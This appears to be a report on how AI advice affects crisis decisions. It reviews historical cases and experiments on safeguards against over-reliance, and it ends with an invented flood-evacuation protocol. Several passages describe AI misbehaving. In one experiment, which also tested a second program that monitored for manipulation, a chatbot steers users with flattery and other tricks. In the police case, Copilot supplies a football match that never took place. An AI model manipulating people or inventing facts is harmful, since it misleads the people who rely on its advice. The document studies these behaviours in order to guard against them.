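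Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided in October 2014 not to base evacuations on SPEEDI's forecasts. It bases the first orders on the reactor's condition and later ones on measured radiation, because it judges that nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release radiation or how much. This avoids sending people the wrong way because of a wrong forecast, but instruments detect contamination only after it has arrived. SPEEDI calculates the movement of air and particles from physical equations, so this case did not involve AI in today's sense.

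### Strikes on Iran in 2026

According to media reports, the targets on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran included a school. It is not established that AI had any part in that mistake.

The US military was using Maven, its main targeting platform, on the day of the strike, and commentators often connect the two because of claims about Maven's speed. But the strike could also have gone wrong because an analyst relied on an old record of what a building was for, someone entered the wrong coordinates, or a missile missed. Maven could have repeated an out-of-date record without any AI model making an error.

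An inquiry into whether AI played a role would need to find out who or what first marked the building as a target, how old the information was, and what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen. The British inspectors could answer questions like these about a football match because they had the documents and the power to interview those involved. The records of a military strike are usually secret, so the answers may not become public for years, if ever.

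### The cases side by side

| Case | AI in today's sense? | What the system indicated | What decision-makers lacked or missed | Did this decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2003 | No, an equation | Damage deeper than the tile | The foam was 400 times the largest volume tested | Doubtful, since managers had already made up their minds |
| Patriot, 2003 | No, fixed criteria | Two allied aircraft were threats | The classification could be wrong | Yes, together with training and procedures |
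| West Midlands Police, 2025 | Yes, Copilot | A match that never took place | The source was a chatbot | Not the original ban; unclear for other claims |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | No, set rules | The aircraft was climbing | The reading on their own equipment | Probably |
| SPEEDI, 2011 | No, a physical simulation | The direction of fallout, but not the dose | The maps themselves | Disputed |
| School in Iran, 2026 | Not established | Not known | Not known | Not known |

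These cases can't show how often such errors happen, because people investigate disasters and not ordinary successes. For example, no board studied the days when Patriot operators correctly held their fire, or the police reports in which Copilot got a fixture right. Suppose crisis teams use one model 100 times and another 10,000 times, and each causes five disasters. There would be five inquiry reports on each, although the first model fails 100 times as often.

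Investigators also work backwards from a known outcome, so the warning that mattered is easier for them to see than it was for people at the time. Columbia's managers had many other problems to deal with, and the crew of the Vincennes had many other readings.

The table is weak evidence about language models, since it includes only one, whose best-documented error came after the decision. Engineers using Crater could at least look up the size of the largest piece of debris in the tests, while a police officer who types a question into Copilot has no comparable figure to check.

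## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that requiring human approval, a common safeguard against bad AI advice, gives a false sense of security. In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, for example, a person approved firing at a misidentified track. Human control can also add risk. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn's piece offers opinion rather than experimental evidence, but it explains why researchers have looked for ways to change how the person judges the advice.

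Safeguards have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice. They classed the effect of the safeguards or other design changes as positive in seven studies and negative in five, and found no explicit effect in six. A crisis team therefore can't assume that adding a safeguard will do no harm. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

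### Answering before seeing the advice

The best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. One design had them answer first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked.

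| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid just under half the damage from wrong advice, but they did not significantly improve overall accuracy, probably because people who resist bad advice also resist some good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs picked the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

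If those rough figures hold, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong 60 percent of the time, as one might be in an unfamiliar crisis, accuracy would rise by about 9 points. The 5-point loss could be partly due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

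In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested having people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, without other safeguards, and measured how much time this added. In their second experiment, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Half the participants worked with countdown timers on the screen.

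| | Saw the advice first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| No timers: time per puzzle | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| No timers: followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 36% |
| Timers: time per puzzle | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Timers: followed wrong or second-best advice | 59% | 44% |
| Timers: accuracy score | 74% | 76% |

Without timers, people who saw the advice first and people who answered first did not differ significantly. Timers made people who saw the advice first follow poor advice more often, and answering first prevented most of that increase. Answering first took 14 seconds more per puzzle and left accuracy about the same.

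The extra 14 seconds matter more when many decisions are waiting. In 20 minutes, someone who sees the advice first can finish about 29 puzzles, compared with about 22 for someone who answers first. A dispatcher with a queue of routine calls might reasonably take the advice first. A mayor with one evacuation to decide loses almost no time by writing down her own estimate before seeing the advice.

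Some people may also need this safeguard more than others. The half of participants who followed poor advice most often got 55 percent of hard puzzles right under time pressure when they saw the advice first, and 70 percent when they answered first. The other half were no more accurate when they answered first. This analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to follow poor advice stayed fairly stable through the session, so an exercise could show which officers have it.

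Answering first and similar designs have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about mental-health emergencies with a biased AI, and three forcing designs failed to help. This task is closer to a crisis decision than choosing ingredients is, so the result matters more than its brief mention suggests.

*AI Watchdog* also tested a lighter safeguard, in which a second program watched a chatbot conversation for manipulation and warned the user. The chatbot used flattery and other tricks to steer 150 people as they planned a trip and a work presentation. People with no protection went along with the chatbot 71.7 percent of the time. The rate was 53.7 percent when people could dismiss the warning with a click. When they had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, it was 63.0 percent, which was not significantly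 different from the rate with no protection.

The experiment had 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written reply did harm. It does suggest that a warning can work even if it interrupts people only briefly. The warnings helped even though about a third of them appeared where the researchers had planned no manipulation. But the study took only 30 to 40 minutes, and a duty officer who has seen false warnings every night for a month may dismiss the next one without reading it.

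### Flags, probabilities and warnings

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared AI reports that describe a danger with ones that recommend a response. Clinicians and lay people read summaries of calls to a mental-health crisis line and chose between medical help and the police. A biased model that recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men shifted participants' choices in that direction, but their choices stayed unbiased when the model only flagged a risk of violence.

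A flag reports a risk and leaves the person to decide what it justifies. A flood report could therefore give the chance that water will reach a district without adding "evacuate now". This takes no extra time to read, though it may take longer to act on. Flags suit people who know how to respond to them, but a minister facing her first flood may not know what a 15 percent risk calls for, and may be slower to take the action that a good recommendation would have prompted.

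Probabilities help most when users know how high the probability must be before they should act. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants played managers of a road company who had to decide each day whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Those who saw how uncertain the forecast was made better decisions, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only the expected overnight temperature. A manager can weigh a 30 percent chance of freezing against the cost of salt, but can't do this with only a forecast low of 1 degree.

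Later evidence is less consistent. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. One reason may be that people can learn from a confidence figure that they should be careful, but not what else to choose. It is also unclear whether the benefit holds under time pressure. A mayor who has already agreed to evacuate at 10 percent can act on a forecast of 15 percent in seconds, but without an agreed threshold may lose time debating what 15 percent means.

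In three experiments with medical decisions, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that warnings about errors made a biased AI less influential. Emphasising how often the AI was wrong worked better than stating how often it was right, although both give the same information. An agency that has measured its tool's accuracy could, at no cost, label the tool "wrong in one case out of five" instead of "80 percent accurate".

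### When explanations make things worse

Explanations might work as a safeguard by helping readers spot an AI's mistakes. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants read a few facts about a person, then judged whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

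The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

Extremely persuasive explanations also made people take longer to answer. The full delay, which is what matters in a crisis, was longer than Marusich and colleagues measured, because they started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, on the screen.

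*Black Box Warfare* was more favourable to explanations, finding that they made Israeli personnel less averse to AI advice and more thoughtful about it. The two results are compatible if explanations mainly make people rely on AI more. Greater reliance helps officers who reject too much good advice but harms those who already accept too much. A team should find out which problem it has before asking for longer explanations. To help readers catch errors, it would probably do better to ask for facts they can check, such as the time of the last gauge reading.

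### Agreeing the threshold before the crisis

The safeguards described so far all take effect once the advice arrives. Aid agencies have tried making most of the decision before a crisis, an approach they call anticipatory action. An agency and its donors agree on a forecast level, a sum of money and a list of recipients. When the forecast passes that level, the agency pays without further meetings.

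Agencies used this method in Bangladesh in 2020, sending cash to families before a flood reached its peak. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared families who received the money with similar families who did not. Those who received it were less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. This is encouraging evidence for sending cash before a flood, but it doesn't show how much the timing helped, because the study didn't include a comparison with families who received the same money later. The study also didn't test AI, and sending cash is a much easier decision to automate than ordering an evacuation.

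People who set a threshold for action in advance still have to argue about costs, false alarms and who gets help, but they do so months before a flood, when they have time to consult lawyers and hydrologists. During the flood, they only have to read the forecast and carry out the plan. In Valencia, officials spent part of the evening of the flood on legal doubts and the wording of an alert, which they could have settled months earlier.

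A threshold works only as well as the measurement it relies on. If Valencia had agreed to send an alert when the flow in the Poyo ravine passed 300 cubic metres a second, the morning's reading of 264 would not have triggered it, but the 1,686 later reported by email would have. That could have saved most of the 88 minutes between the email and the actual alert, but none of the hours before the email. A trigger based on rainfall upstream might have gone off sooner but caused more false alarms.

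Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a river floods badly in one year out of five, and an agency's payment trigger catches 80 percent of the floods but also goes off in 10 percent of the other years. Over 100 years, the agency would pay 24 times on average, including 8 false alarms, and miss 4 floods. If it lowered the threshold to catch 95 percent of floods, and the trigger then went off in 25 percent of the other years, it would miss 1 flood but pay 39 times. With the same budget, each payment would be almost 40 percent smaller.

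The harm from a false alarm depends on the action. A poor family can still use cash that arrives in a year without a flood, so the agency can set a low threshold for sending it. An unnecessary evacuation disrupts lives and may make people less willing to leave next time. A missed flood is worse than either if the agency treats the lack of a trigger as proof that nothing is wrong. A sensible rule would let leaders act before the trigger goes off if they see danger themselves, but require a written reason for holding back after it does. Nobody seems to have tested that rule in an experiment.

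### A protocol for one flood

The following protocol combines these safeguards for an invented town. No one has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for its steps varies a lot.

At 15:00 an AI report gives a 6 percent chance that the river will flood the low-lying district that evening. As in the earlier evacuation example, evacuating does 10 units of harm and being caught by the water does 100, so the town has agreed to evacuate if the chance is above 10 percent. Clearing the district takes two hours and the water can't arrive before 19:00. The mayor sets a deadline of 16:30 for deciding, which leaves half an hour to spare.

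| When | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| In the spring | The council agrees the 10 percent threshold, confirms who may order people out and writes the alert | One evaluated cash scheme; no test with evacuations |
| 15:00 | The mayor and a flood engineer each write down an estimate before they open the report | Experiments show less reliance on bad advice, but not better overall accuracy |
| 15:05 | They read the report, which gives a probability and the AI's past error rate but no recommendation | Experiments on roads and medical or mental-health decisions |
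| 15:10 | An aide checks the claims that could change the decision | Only reasonable |
| 15:15 | The deputy mayor argues against the provisional decision for five minutes | Only reasonable |
| 15:20 | The mayor writes down what would reverse the decision | Only reasonable |
| 16:30 at the latest | Checking stops and the mayor acts on what she knows | Only reasonable |

Spring preparation could also include the two minutes of reading that made NATO officials less overconfident. It could include practice at judging real gauge readings too, since skill at the task may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice.

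**What to check first.** The report contains dozens of claims, including the number of shelter beds, the state of the roads and a falling reading at a gauge upstream. An error about beds would cause discomfort but would not change the order. The gauge could. If it works, the chance of a flood is 6 percent. The engineer thinks there is a 15 percent chance that debris has blocked it, in which case the chance of a flood would be 40 percent. The overall chance is therefore:

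0.85 × 6% + 0.15 × 40% = 11.1%

Leaving people where they are would lead to an average loss of 11.1 units, and evacuating at once would lead to a loss of 10. A phone call to check the gauge first would let the mayor keep people at home if it works and evacuate them if it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 10 = 6.6. That is 3.4 units less than evacuating at once, a reduction of more than a third. The aide should call someone who can see the river, because asking the AI again would probably produce the same answer from the same faulty reading.

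The mayor is inclined to wait, so the deputy has to make the best case for leaving. Because this is his assigned job, he avoids the awkwardness of reopening a consensus unasked, which troubled participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop. He should use sources other than the AI report, such as rainfall since the last gauge reading, and name one observation that would show who is right.

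This step has less experimental support than it may seem to. None of the three designs in the study by Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the study as having done so. The closest evidence is that executives who talked to their peers became more cautious about the Nvidia share price, but nobody had told them to disagree.

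The mayor decides to wait and writes down what would reverse that decision. She will evacuate if the river at the old bridge rises by 20 centimetres in half an hour, or if nobody has confirmed the gauge reading by 16:30. Writing this down makes it harder to explain away a bad sign later. If she orders an evacuation, she also needs a condition for letting people return. It should require more than one reassuring forecast, because forecasts can change back and forth between runs.

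Checking should stop once no remaining answer could change the order. If a farmer reports at 15:40 that branches have jammed the gauge and the water is near the top of the bank, the chance of a flood is at least 40 percent. The mayor should then send the alert immediately, even if the aide is still counting shelter beds.

If no one has reached the gauge by 16:30, she should evacuate, because the 11.1 percent chance of a flood is above the 10 percent threshold. That default depends on the engineer's guess that there is a 15 percent chance the gauge has failed. If the chance of gauge failure were below about 12 percent, the overall chance of a flood would fall under 10 percent and the default would be to stay. The engineer should therefore check in the spring how often that gauge has failed in past floods.
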